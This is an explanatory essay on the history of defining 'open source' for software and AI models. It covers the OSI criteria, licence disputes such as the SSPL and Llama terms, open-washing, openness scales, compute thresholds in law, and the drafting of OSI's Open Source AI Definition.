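# What the dispute over "open source AI" shows about defining AI safety terms in law

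## How a definition works, and how "open source" got one (1998–2021)

Open source is a way of releasing a work, usually software, on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share it for any purpose, together with the material needed to modify it. The term dates from 1998, and for two decades people used it mostly for computer programs. From 2022 on, companies released artificial intelligence (AI) models that they called open source, often with restrictions. The companies, software activists, a standards body and the European Union disagreed over which models qualify. Since 2023, lawmakers have also been defining the most advanced AI models, the risks those models pose, and the conditions under which a developer may release one.

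Well before the argument about AI, open source had a written definition, an organisation that applied it, and a hard case in which a database company tried to get that organisation to approve a restrictive licence.

### What a definition does and who can change it

A definition determines which things a word covers. In law, it can also determine which companies have to report, test or pay. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that nobody can enforce or obey a rule about a class of products without some way to tell which products belong to it. If the boundary is vague, cautious firms do more than the law requires and others break it without knowing.

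A definition's force depends on the kind of text that contains it. A private body can write a voluntary standard and revise it under its own procedures, but the standard binds only those who choose to follow it or write it into a contract. Only a legislature can pass or amend a statute, and amending one is slow because a bill can fail at many points. A government agency issues regulations using power that a statute has given it. The agency can usually spell out a statutory definition but cannot override it. In the United States, it must normally publish its proposal, take comments and answer them, which takes from several months to several years. Guidelines have less force than regulations. A public authority uses them to explain how it reads a law and can revise them without going back to the legislature, but a court may read the law differently. The European Commission issues such guidelines,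 and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over what the law means.

A dispute about electric motors shows how these texts interact. A US energy statute defines "small electric motor", and in 2010 the Department of Energy, which sets efficiency standards for such motors, issued a regulation interpreting the term to cover motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. The manufacturers' trade association sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. In 2011 a federal court upheld the regulation. It found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, and a doctrine called Chevron deference required courts to accept reasonable agency readings of ambiguous statutes. The Supreme Court abolished that doctrine in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. A court now follows an agency's reading only as far as it finds the reading persuasive, unless Congress has expressly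 told the agency to define the term. Judges can therefore change what a definition covers without changing its wording, and a US agency that tries to sharpen a vague statutory phrase about AI is in a weaker legal position than the Department of Energy was in 2011.

### The Open Source Definition

The ideas behind open source come from the free software movement of the 1980s, which arose in response to software that companies sold without letting users see or change the code. The movement's test is a list of four freedoms, which the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* numbers from 0 to 3:

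- freedom 0, to run the program for any purpose;
- freedom 1, to study how it works and change it;
- freedom 2, to redistribute copies;
- freedom 3, to distribute modified copies.

The numbering is odd because the project had three freedoms around 1990, then decided that the freedom to run the program was more basic than any of them and put it first.

Freedoms 1 and 3 mean little without source code. Programmers write in a language people can read, and a program called a compiler turns that text into machine instructions that a computer can run but that people can hardly edit. The GNU Project therefore defines source code as the "preferred form" of the program for making changes, so the recipient must get the same form the developer edits. This rules out handing over deliberately scrambled or machine-generated text and calling it source.

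The phrase "open source" came out of a meeting in Palo Alto on 3 February 1998, shortly after the browser company Netscape announced it would publish its code. According to the Open Source Initiative's history (2006), the participants wanted a label for the practical, commercial case for sharing code, without the politics of "free software", and adopted Christine Peterson's suggestion. Eric Raymond and Bruce Perens founded the Open Source Initiative (OSI) later that month. Perens had already drafted guidelines for Debian, a volunteer project that distributes the Linux operating system, and OSI revised them and removed the references to Debian to create its definition. It has since added one criterion, in 2004, and otherwise changed only minor wording.

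The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006) is a test for licences, with ten short criteria. It does not assess a program's quality or why a company released it. The licence must allow modified versions and redistribution without a royalty. The program must come with source code in the preferred form for modification. Criterion 5 forbids discrimination against persons or groups, and criterion 6 forbids limits on the field in which people use the program, such as business or genetic research. Criterion 9 stops a licence from restricting other software distributed alongside the licensed program. A licence either passes or fails. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, consider this too limiting for AI systems, whose parts a developer can open separately.

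OSI applies the criteria through a review described in *The License Review process* (Open Source Initiative, 2006). The author of a new licence sends it to a public mailing list, where anyone may comment. After about 60 days, a committee judges whether the list has reached a consensus and makes a recommendation, and the board votes. Under the present rules, OSI can reject a licence if there is a consensus that it fails to ensure software freedom, even when nobody can name the criterion it breaks, and OSI is not bound by its past approvals of similar terms. So the text of the definition hardly changes, while reviewers keep a good deal of room for judgement. The GNU Project instead revises the wording of its definition often and publishes a list of the changes.

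### A term without a trademark

OSI applied to trademark "open source" but let the application lapse. Raymond, then its president, explained in June 1999 that the US trademark office would almost certainly refuse it because the phrase was too descriptive (Open Source Initiative, *Open Source Certification*, 2007). OSI would instead license a certification mark, "OSI Certified", for software under approved licences. For the phrase itself, Raymond wrote, "we must rely on market pressure". He said buyers should read the licence and refuse software that claimed the name without meeting the definition.

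The legal position has changed little. In *Open Source Property*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2020) found that OSI's four US registrations covered its own name and its approved-licence badge. Governments do rely on OSI's work. The Open Source Initiative's *International Authority & Recognition* collects examples, including official guidance that sends agencies to OSI's website to check whether licences are compatible. But a reference in guidance is only a recommendation, and Mitchell (2023) had seen no credible legal theory under which using the phrase "open source" against OSI's wishes would be unlawful.

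One US lawsuit came close to supplying such a theory. Neo4j, a database company, had released a product under a well-known open source licence, the Affero General Public License (AGPL), with an added restriction called the Commons Clause. A small firm, PureThink, removed the clause and promoted the result as free and open source. In March 2022 the Ninth Circuit upheld an order stopping this promotion in *Neo4j, Inc. v. Purethink, LLC*, because the licence gave PureThink no right to remove the clause and the claim was therefore "literally false". In *Court affirms it's false advertising to claim software is Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative welcomed the ruling as confirmation of what it had always held.

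That reading goes too far. As Mitchell (2022) pointed out, the court ruled against the defendants for removing a restriction, and in favor of the company that had added it. Kühn (2022), in *An Erroneous Preliminary Injunction Granted in Neo4j v. PureThink*, added that the order was preliminary, bound only the defendants and set no precedent. The order does treat "free and open source" as a claim that can be true or false in advertising, but it does not mention OSI or its definition, so it leaves open whose test a court would use.

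### The MongoDB case

The effect of market pressure became clearer when MongoDB, another database company, wrote its own licence. MongoDB and other firms complained that cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) sold hosted versions of open source databases without contributing in proportion. MongoDB had been using the AGPL, a copyleft licence, which requires anyone who passes the software on to pass on the same freedoms. The licence that replaced it, the Server Side Public License (SSPL), went much further. Section 13 required anyone who offered the database to others as a service to publish the source code of the surrounding software too, including management, monitoring, backup and user-interface programs, so that a user could run a copy of the whole service. Eliot Horowitz of MongoDB sent the licence to OSI's review list on 16 October 2018, in a message preserved in Debian's *MongoDB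 Server Side Public License, Version 1 (SSPL v1)* (2018).

Reviewers objected that nobody could comply, since some of the surrounding software would be proprietary or under incompatible licences. They also objected that the clause reached other people's programs, an issue under criterion 9. In November Horowitz submitted a second version, which exempted basic system components and let service operators use other approved licences for code they could not relicense. In February 2019 he proposed a third wording, which covered only services that got their main purpose or value from the database itself. Perens replied in the Open Source Initiative's *Approval* thread that the redrafting "was not responsive to the objections". His objection was to how much a service operator had to publish, and the February wording instead narrowed the range of services that had to publish.

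In January 2019 DevClass' *Red Hat/Fedora decide MongoDB's SSLP doesn't fit* reported that Fedora, a Linux distribution, had put the SSPL on its list of bad licences and that its sponsor Red Hat had dropped MongoDB support from its main commercial product. On 9 March Horowitz (2019), in *Approval*, withdrew the licence from review. He still believed that it met the definition, but he accepted that there was no consensus to approve it. MongoDB kept the licence but stopped claiming that it was open source, and Horowitz promised that the company's website would make clear that OSI had not approved it.

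OSI therefore never formally voted the SSPL down. Its board settled the matter in January 2021, after Elastic, which makes the search engine Elasticsearch, adopted the licence in a post titled "Doubling Down on Open". OSI's *The SSPL is Not an Open Source License* called such licences "fauxpen" and described the use of the open source name for them as "deception, plain and simple". The mailing list had worried about criterion 9, but the board cited criterion 6, because Elastic's stated aim was to restrict cloud providers. OSI's current review rules use the SSPL as their example of a licence that nobody could comply with. The verdict stayed the same while the reasons for it changed, which suggests that the reviewers' shared judgement mattered at least as much as the ten criteria.

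Some of the companies that defied that judgement later returned to open source licences. In August 2024 Elastic added the AGPL as an option, and its founder wrote with delight that the company could use the term "Open Source" again. Redis, a database company that had moved to the SSPL in March 2024, did the same in May 2025. Its chief executive, Trollope (2025), conceded in *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license* that the SSPL was "not truly open source" and gave OSI's position as the reason. The creator of Redis, who writes as antirez, gave the software community's refusal to accept the licence as much weight as OSI's. But both companies reported that their years under restrictive licences had achieved their purpose, since Amazon now maintained separate versions of their software. They lost goodwill along with the name, and they put up with that until they no longer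 needed the restriction.

### The parts of an AI model

The Open Source Definition assumes that a program has a source, a text that somebody wrote and can edit. An AI model has no exact equivalent. The large models of the 2020s are neural networks, which are long sequences of arithmetic that depend on billions of numbers called weights or parameters. Programmers don't choose these numbers themselves. They collect training data, which for a language model means trillions of words and word fragments (tokens), and write code to clean and convert it. They also write training code that runs the data through the network and adjusts the weights step by step until its predictions improve. The Open Source Initiative's *Clarifying Misunderstandings About the Open Source AI Definition* says that anyone can reliably rebuild the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, from its source, whereas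 even a large model's creators struggle to repeat its training.

A model has open weights if people can download its parameters, whatever its licence says and whatever else the developer withholds. With the weights alone, users can run the model and adapt it by further training (fine-tuning), but they cannot inspect the data it learned from or retrain it from scratch without some of that data. This makes the "preferred form" for modification hard to identify. Engineers who adapt a model usually start from the weights, which suggests that the weights are the preferred form, but a developer who wants to change the model thoroughly goes back to the data and the code. OSI answered this question in its Open Source AI Definition of 2024.

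Lawmakers needed a different fact about models, one that they could count. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

During training, a network needs roughly two operations per weight to make a prediction for each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would take about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and well below the 10^26 that US lawmakers have favoured. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need over 3,000 years to reach 10^26, and ten thousand such chips would need about 116 days. Developers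 can estimate the figure before training, so they know early whether a rule will apply to them. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so the figure can become a poor measure of the risk that worried legislators.

### Dilution and the direction of pressure

A definition can be diluted, or lose its force, in three ways. People can misapply the label without changing the text, as OSI accused Elastic of doing; critics call this open-washing when the label is "open". The people in charge of the text can weaken it, as OSI would have done had it relaxed criterion 6 to let the SSPL in. Or technology can change until the text no longer fits. US export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon exceeded the threshold, the Clinton administration raised it repeatedly,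 and eventually the measure itself went out of date, leaving the controls "ineffective at best" for several years, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

Companies try to widen definitions that benefit them and narrow those that impose duties. A label such as "open" or "safe" attracts customers and goodwill, so companies want it to cover their products. MongoDB redrafted its licence twice, trying to qualify as open source. The motor manufacturers of 2010 wanted their larger products excluded from the class of small electric motors because that class carried efficiency standards, and their lawsuit would have narrowed it. In AI, the corresponding categories are the legal classes of advanced models, whose developers must report, test or document what they build. One company can try to widen one definition while narrowing another, and where a law exempts open source products from its duties,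 widening the definition of "open" is also a way to avoid those duties.

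## How restricted models came to be called open source (2022–2026)

*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) credits the research group EleutherAI with the first use of "open source" for a large language model, its GPT-NeoX-20B of 2022. EleutherAI released the model's weights, training code and training data. By July 2023 Meta was applying the phrase to Llama 2, although it did not release the training data and the largest technology companies needed Meta's permission to use the model.

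### BLOOM's responsible-use licence

The word began to be used more loosely between those two releases, with BLOOM. BigScience, a research project with more than 1,000 contributors from 66 countries, built this multilingual language model. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models, coordinated the project, and the French government subsidised its supercomputer time (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, 2025).

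BigScience had released the resources it used to build BLOOM under Apache 2.0, an open source licence. For the model itself, BigScience (2022) wrote the Responsible AI License (RAIL), dated 19 May 2022. It grants a perpetual, irrevocable right to copy, modify and distribute BLOOM without payment, but paragraph 5 forbids using the model, or anything derived from it, "for the specified restricted uses", which an attachment lists. This removes freedom 0, the freedom to run the work for any purpose, and violates criterion 6 of the Open Source Definition, on fields of use. Paragraph 5 also requires licensees to impose the same restrictions on their own users. RAIL thus uses the copyleft mechanism of licences such as the AGPL to pass on restrictions.

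Under paragraph 7, the licensor reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", and users should make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. People who have already downloaded the weights could probably ignore both terms, but the terms fit poorly with the freedom to change a work and keep one's own version.

One of the license's use restrictions is sensible but can catch harmless users. It forbids spreading machine-generated text without saying that a machine wrote it. In the thread that yjernite opened, *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher in linguistic steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text, objected that the clause affected the whole field. Attaching such a notice would make a message less well hidden.

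BigScience did not call its licence open source. The licence's preamble speaks of "an open and permissive character while striving for responsible use", and *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, by people who helped to write the licence, describes the use restrictions as a meaningful difference from ordinary software licensing. In August 2022, though, a version with almost the same terms was released for other models as the *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, with "open" now in the title.

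### Llama and the 700 million limit

When Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said, "Open source drives innovation." Fortune (2023) quoted the remark alongside a "little-noticed clause" in the model's terms.

Section 2 of Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* requires a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users in the month before the release to ask Meta for a licence, which Meta may grant "in its sole discretion". Until Meta does, the company has no rights under the agreement. For those few companies the clause removes all four freedoms, and it plainly discriminates against persons or groups, which criterion 5 forbids. The threshold applies only at the release date, so a start-up that grew past 700 million later would keep its rights to Llama 2, although it would face a new count with each new version. Like MongoDB's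 licence, the clause blocks large competitors without affecting most users.

The Llama 2 license also barred every licensee from using the model or its outputs "to improve any other large language model". This ruled out distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs) unless the result was itself a version of Llama. Freedom 0 is the freedom to use software for any purpose, including building a rival model, so this term removes it too.

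The licence also incorporates an acceptable use policy. Much of it bans things the law already forbids, such as fraud and human trafficking, and so does not restrict honest users. But the policy also bans use in lawful fields that it classes as dangerous, including military work, the nuclear industry and the operation of critical infrastructure. A power company that used Llama 2 to help run its grid would be in breach. OSI's board had objected to the same kind of limit on fields of use in the SSPL in 2021.

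The licence itself defines the product as "Meta's proprietary Llama 2", which is hard to square with what Zuckerberg was saying in public.

In later versions of the license, Meta dropped its ban on using Llama to improve other models but required developers to advertise Llama. Llama 3 still carried the ban, according to *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024). By September 2024, Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) allowed developers to train other models on Llama's outputs, but if they distributed the result, they had to put "Llama" at the beginning of its name. Anyone distributing Llama or a product containing it also had to display the words "Built with Llama".

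Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* kept the 700 million limit and added an exclusion. The copy of its terms in ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of licences, denies some users the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. In a talk reproduced in the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, Gabriel Toscano of Duke University described this exclusion as a ban on use within the EU, possibly in response to new regulation there.

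### What the word was worth

Much of the benefit Meta wanted came from making its models downloadable. In a passage Davies quotes in *What is open source AI?*, Zuckerberg said on a February 2024 earnings call that open source software often becomes an industry standard, and that when other companies build on Meta's technology, Meta can more easily bring their innovations into its own products. Linåker and colleagues recount that a leaked Google memo made a similar case, proposing that Google own the ecosystem by "letting open source work for us". Meta could have gained this benefit under a more modest label, since developers adopt a model for what it can do.

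Calling a model "open source" gave it a reputation that other people had built over 25 years. Developers who hear the phrase expect that nobody will withdraw permission to use the model or ask for a fee once their product succeeds. Mark Surman, the head of the Mozilla Foundation, argued that a precise definition would let people build on models like Llama without being "at the whim" of Zuckerberg's goodwill, as reported in The Decoder's *Meta accused of "open washing" AI models, clashing with open-source purists*.

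Regulation gave Meta another possible reason to use the term. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, exempts open source models from some duties, and critics quoted in the same article suspected Meta of stretching the term so that its models would qualify. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) includes policymakers and regulators among the audiences that open-washing aims to influence. The evidence of motive is circumstantial. Meta began calling Llama 2 open source a year before the Act became law, so the exemption better explains why the company kept the term than why it first chose it.

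### What the companies did when asked to stop

OSI objected to Llama's label in 2023 and again in 2025, in a post whose title said that the licence was "still" not open source. Stefano Maffulli, who headed OSI, also raised the matter directly with the companies. In October 2024 he told Davies, writing for Euronews, that Google and Microsoft had stopped using the term for models that were not fully open, and that talks with Meta had produced no result. Meta did not answer Euronews's request for comment. Maffulli had an interest in showing that OSI had influence, and neither Google nor Microsoft confirms his account in the article. The account is still plausible, because companies that had not built a public campaign on the term had little to lose by dropping it.

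Elsewhere, Meta defended itself by rejecting a yes-or-no test of openness, according to The Decoder's summary of reporting by The Economist. It argued that because large language models are costly and complex, openness should be a spectrum, with developers deciding for themselves how to release their work. It added that few models met OSI's draft definition and that none of those was state of the art.

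The argument has some force for training data, which is expensive to assemble and legally difficult to publish. A rule that almost no leading developer can meet may end up describing a small research niche. But the cost of training is irrelevant to the user limit and the list of banned fields, which Meta could have deleted from the licence without releasing anything more. Ali Farhadi, whose Allen Institute for AI publishes the more open OLMo models, said of the Llama models that "we love them, we celebrate them", but that they "are just not open source". Maffulli accused Zuckerberg of "bullying the industry".

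### Measuring openness part by part

A list of what a developer released makes it easier to discuss whether its model should be called open source. Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse published the best-known early attempt at such a list in 2024. According to Lee and colleagues, the pair divided openness into 13 components, including architecture documentation, a data sheet and the licence, and reported a trend of open-washing. Under their method, a critic who accuses a developer of open-washing has to say which component is missing, so others can check the accusation.

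Toscano's 2025 survey covered far more models and looked mainly at one component, the licence. He searched Hugging Face for models tagged "open" or "open source" and analysed the records of about 20,000, though he acknowledged that some of the results did not belong. The largest group had no licence. Toscano gave its share as "about half" in one part of the talk and nearly 60% in another. Apache 2.0 covered around 23% of the models, followed by the MIT licence, another standard open source licence. Custom licences with restrictions, like Llama's, made up a small but growing share.

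On these figures, neglect is more common than deceit. Many uploaders call a model open but never say what others may do with it, and copyright law then gives users very little permission. But a count of models gives a hobbyist's upload the same weight as Llama. Linåker and colleagues cite a finding that 1% of the models on Hugging Face account for 99% of downloads, and Toscano noted that most models build on an existing one, so the licences of a few popular families matter far more than their share of models suggests. He found restrictions in several of these families. A licence for Qwen, the Chinese family that other developers build on most often, limits use in products with more than 100 million active users. The licences for DeepSeek and Grok rely on acceptable use policies, often on a separate web page that the company can change later.

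Toscano thought his sample was roughly a tenth of all the models on the site. Linåker and colleagues put the total at almost two million in the same year, which would make his sample about 1%. His percentages are approximate at best.

### Grades instead of a yes or no

Several researchers have proposed replacing the single test with a scale. The Model Openness Framework, by White and colleagues, sorts models into three classes according to which of the code, data and documentation from a model's life the developer has released under open licences. Class III, "Open Model", is the lowest. Class II, open tooling, adds the software needed to train and test the model, and Class I, open science, covers every stage of the research. Smith and colleagues report that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was placed in Class III in January 2025. Its developer published the weights and training methods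 but not the data.

The framework counts only components under open licences, so on a strict reading, weights under the Llama licence would not qualify for even the lowest class. This is stricter than Meta's description of openness as a spectrum might suggest.

Irene Solaiman's release gradient classifies AI systems by how they are released. As Linåker and colleagues summarise it, the gradient has six tiers, from fully closed to fully open, each with its own drawbacks and benefits. The intermediate tiers include access through an API, where users send requests to a model on the developer's computers, and release of the weights for download. Paris and colleagues point out that a downloaded model gives users privacy and independence that an API cannot guarantee. The gradient was made for weighing the risks and benefits of a release, and a model can rank near the open end even if its licence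 imposes many restrictions.

Meta's spectrum shares the vocabulary of these scales, but it lets the developer decide both how open to be and what to call the result. With the Model Openness Framework, an outsider can check the files and licences and assign the model a class that the developer may not like. Paris and colleagues observe that the lack of an agreed meaning makes actual cases of open-washing harder to identify, and a scale helps only if people agree to use the same one.

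Even with a scale of three classes, a statute that exempts open models from a duty would have to say which classes are exempt. Companies just below the cutoff would have the same reason to argue about it that Meta had to argue about the term "open source". The advantage of a scale is that the argument would concern a named component, such as the training code, and a regulator could see what the company wanted to withhold.

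### What people do with the weights

Many people who run these models care less about the label than the organisations arguing over it do. Lee and colleagues studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run language models on their own machines. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025 and used software to sort the posts into 56 topics. They kept 23 topics, along with some posts the software could not place, then closely read a sample of the most-discussed posts (the paper gives its size as 134 in one place and 124 in another).

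The members the paper calls purists split into two camps. One held that an open source model must come with everything needed to rebuild it, including the data. The other read the old software rules literally and concluded that a developer need only publish the code for running a model, and users could bring their own weights. Its reasoning was that open source licences had never required a program's icons and other assets to be open. The definition, written for software in 1998, can apparently support both views.

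The pragmatists judged a release by what it let them do. They valued being able to keep private data on their own computers, avoid sudden changes to an online service and remove a model's refusals. They knew that Meta withheld its data and used a restrictive licence, but did not mind much, since almost none of them could afford to retrain a model and none expected to reach 700 million users. One called the source of a language model "economically useless" compared with its weights.

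This weakens the claim that the label deceives people, at least in this community. Lee and colleagues conclude that partial openness there is "neither obscured nor passively accepted", and they ask critics to be more precise about what counts as open-washing. Their evidence is limited because the forum is named after Meta's model, its members are unusually well informed, one researcher did all the coding, and they do not report how many members held each view. Enthusiasts' indifference to a restriction also does not help a company subject to it, or a legislator who has taken the word "open" at face value.

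### "Open weights", and the labels of 2026

The forum's pragmatists were describing open weights, and that gradually became the usual term. Toscano distinguished it from "open access", which means a model is publicly available, and from "open source", which also requires the code, the data and a licence that guarantees the four freedoms.

Meta itself now uses the narrower term "open-weight". Earlier in 2026 the company had turned away from open releases with Muse Spark, a proprietary model whose launch *Life After Llama* called a significant loss for developers. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta changed course on 10 August, when it released Muse Glimmer, a small model under Apache 2.0, and promised to publish the weights of a stronger one. The stronger model came out on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark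 Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) uses "open-weight" throughout and keeps "open-source" for an unrelated piece of software. The model's licence has "limited commercial terms", which let many developers use it for free, so the kind of restrictions that started the dispute remain under a more accurate name. The announcement gives no reason for the choice of word, so the change can't simply be credited to OSI's campaign. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Muse Wonder, a more advanced model, remains closed.

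Other developers' labels are less consistent. OpenAI, which had long opposed opening its leading models, released two smaller ones under Apache 2.0 in August 2025. Mistral, a French developer, puts some models under a licence that forbids commercial supply without a separate agreement, whatever the customer's size. The consultancy IntuitionLabs finds that almost every vendor now describes its release as "open".

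The term "open weights" also has a weakness, because it doesn't specify the licence. Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open are both called open weights, but Glimmer has a standard open source licence and Spark Open has Meta's own commercial conditions. The programmer Simon Willison noticed the difference at once and welcomed Glimmer's "clean" licence as a step up from "the janky Llama licenses of old" (Willison 2026).

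The older phrase, "open source", is still in use. Geo News' *Meta launches new AI model Muse Glimmer as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) calls Glimmer open-weight but also reports Zuckerberg asking for lower American barriers to "open-source" models. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced the model as "open source!" on the day of its release. That is true of the licence, Apache 2.0, but the licence does not require Meta to publish the training data or training code.

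## How the Open Source Initiative defined open source AI (2022–2026)

In 2022, OSI took up the question of whether a licence like Muse Glimmer's is enough by itself to make a model open source. Its definition of open source software depends on the "preferred form" for making changes, and nobody had settled what that form is for a neural network. On 28 October 2024, OSI released version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), under which the licence is not enough. A developer must also publish the training code and a full description of the training data, which OSI calls "data information". The developer does not have to publish all the data, and most of the dispute over the OSAID has been about this.

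### The deadline and the people

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) began with a podcast and panel discussions. By its own account, it at first planned to draft the definition during 2024 and finish in 2025, much like the free software movement's consultation on version 3 of its main copyleft licence. The partners it approached in early 2023 all thought this too slow. They feared that "open source AI" would become a generic phrase and that EU regulators would define it without them. So the board set a deadline of October 2024. It also required that the definition have support from people who build, deploy and use AI and from people whom AI decisions affect, and that it come with examples of existing systems that met it.

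A grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation funded the outreach. In autumn 2023 OSI hired the firm Do Big Good to run the drafting by "co-design", in which the people affected by a decision help make it. OSI's counts of the participants vary. Its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) claims over 100 people from 27 countries, while the earlier account of the process gives just over 50 volunteers from nearly 30 countries. The smaller figure probably leaves out people who only attended a workshop.

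OSI estimated that 31% of the volunteers developed open source AI and 46% deployed it. Three days after the definition's release, Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, published *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (Kühn, 2024). In it, he asked where the painters, novelists and musicians had been, since developers train models on their work.

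### Four groups and a vote

Participants at workshops in Monterey, Raleigh and Addis Ababa adapted the four freedoms to AI in late 2023 with little difficulty, and version 1.0 of the definition kept their wording. It was harder to decide which parts of a system people need in order to exercise the freedoms.

In February 2024, 32 volunteers split into four online groups, each reviewing one system: Llama 2, BLOOM, EleutherAI's Pythia models, or OpenCV, a collection of computer vision software. They worked from the list of components in an early version of the Model Openness Framework. For each component, members voted on whether a person needs it to use, study, modify or share the system, and recorded their initialed votes in a public spreadsheet. OSI added up the votes and graded training code, the code for running the model, the architecture and the parameters as "required", and code for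 preparing the data as "likely required". It graded the training data sets one level lower, as "maybe required".

OSI then set the cutoff just above the data sets, which left training data out of the definition. It concedes that the cutoff was arbitrary and says it wanted to test whether a definition without training data would let in a system that was plainly not open source, such as Llama 2.

In September 2024 a participant in OSI's online forum noticed that only members of the Llama 2 group had been allowed to vote minus one. In the forum thread *We heard you*, OSI's staff agreed that the groups' totals should not have been added together. The organisers had dropped negative votes after the Llama 2 group because they found them complicated, then overlooked the difference when they counted. Two of that group's eight members worked for Meta, and the critic who had checked the figures saw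 an obvious pattern in their negative votes on data. But the same critic found that the votes of Stefano Zacchiroli, a computer scientist in Paris, had hurt the case for data most, even though he believed that people need the data to study and modify a model. Presumably his negative votes on the other two freedoms cancelled his positive ones.

OSI recounted without the negative votes and got the same grades. Another participant in *We heard you* thought the arithmetic didn't matter, because the votes had split about evenly over data and making data optional was a political decision that OSI was entitled to make. This seems right. A few dozen practitioners can report what they use when they modify a model, but their votes could not settle how much disclosure a developer owes the public in return for a valuable name.

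Other complaints concerned the pace. One objector in *We heard you* compared the process to "a train speeding toward a predetermined outcome", with endorsers lined up before the board had voted. Companies whose employees had volunteered complained that the drafting moved too fast, and too publicly, for anyone to get an official position approved. OSI listed these objections alongside its account of the process and concluded, among other lessons, that it should have allowed more time.

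### What version 1.0 requires

In version 1.0 of its definition, the Open Source Initiative keeps the test for open source software, which requires access to the preferred form for making modifications. For machine learning, it says this form has three elements.

Data information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". It must include a complete description of all the training data, covering where the data came from and how the developer chose, labelled, processed and filtered them. It must also list all the data that are publicly available or supplied by third parties, and where to get them, even if there is a fee.

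In OSI's AI definition, "code" means the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered the data. OSI's software definition never required an open compiler, and some people asked why the AI definition should require open training code. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says that compilers are standardised, so they are usually interchangeable, but training code is not standardised.

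"Parameters" means the weights and similar settings. The text mentions checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training, only as an example of what developers might include. OSI takes no position on whether copyright covers weights, but it asks for an explicit statement that they are free for everyone to use.

The same requirements apply whether a developer calls its release a system, a model or a set of weights, so a developer cannot meet the definition just by calling its release "open source weights".

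OSI sorts training data into four classes by what the law allows a developer to do with the data, and states what the developer must provide for each class.

| Class of data | What it covers | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Data that anyone may copy, change and pass on | Share the data |
| Public | Data that others can inspect for as long as they stay online | Give full details of where to find them |
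| Obtainable | Data that others can get, sometimes by paying | Give full details of where to get them |
| Unshareable | Data that the developer cannot lawfully pass on, such as medical records | Describe them in detail, including how the developer collected them |

The description of unshareable data is meant to let a hospital assemble a data set with the same structure from its own patients' records and train its own version of the model.

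These four classes appear in OSI's answers to questions but not in the OSAID. According to the answers, developers must share open data. The OSAID requires descriptions and lists, and does not plainly require anyone to share the data. Suppose a company writes a million training examples, owns all the rights and keeps them private. Under the four classes it should publish them, because no law prevents it, but under the text of version 1.0 it could describe them thoroughly and keep them private. A committee that knows what it meant can manage despite this gap. The gap would cause more trouble in a contract or a court, where the text counts for more than OSI's explanations.

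### How the data clause changed

The clause went through several wordings in 2024, and the drafts show movement in both directions.

| Version | What the information must make possible | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0.7.1 | Nothing specified; only "sufficiently detailed" information on the training | A list of things it "may include" |
| 0.0.8 | A skilled person can "recreate" an equivalent system with "the same or similar data" | Examples, such as provenance and cleaning methods |
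| Release candidate 1 | A skilled person can "build" an equivalent system | A "detailed description" of all data, and lists of public and obtainable data |
| Release candidate 2 and version 1.0 | As in release candidate 1 | A "complete description", now including how the developer filtered the data, and the same lists |

Version 0.0.7.1 of the Open Source Initiative's draft *The Open Source AI Definition* called its data requirement "data transparency" and listed the data sets themselves among the optional components whose release OSI would appreciate. Version 0.0.8 kept the data sets optional but added the skilled person, a concept borrowed from legal writing, which gave the requirement a purpose against which a reviewer could check a release.

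The biggest rewrite came with the first release candidate, about six weeks after version 0.0.9 of 22 August. OSI turned the examples into obligations and asked for lists that outsiders can check item by item. It also required the training code to be complete and allowed copyleft terms. In *The Open Source AI Definition v.1.0-RC1 is available for comments*, OSI credits comments from five online town halls, its forum, and events in Europe, China, India, Senegal and Argentina. The pressure for disclosure came mostly from people who wanted all the data, but OSI required better descriptions of the data instead.

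But the same rewrite dropped the words "using the same or similar data". Under the older wording, a reviewer could ask whether a skilled person with comparable data would end up with a comparable model. Under the newer wording, it is unclear what data the skilled person is assumed to have. The new text also explicitly mentions unshareable data, so a model trained on such data can qualify. Few people seem to have noticed the deletion. When version 1.0 came out, Ayah Bdeir, who led AI strategy at the Mozilla Foundation, praised it for the deleted phrase, as quoted in ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available* (2024).

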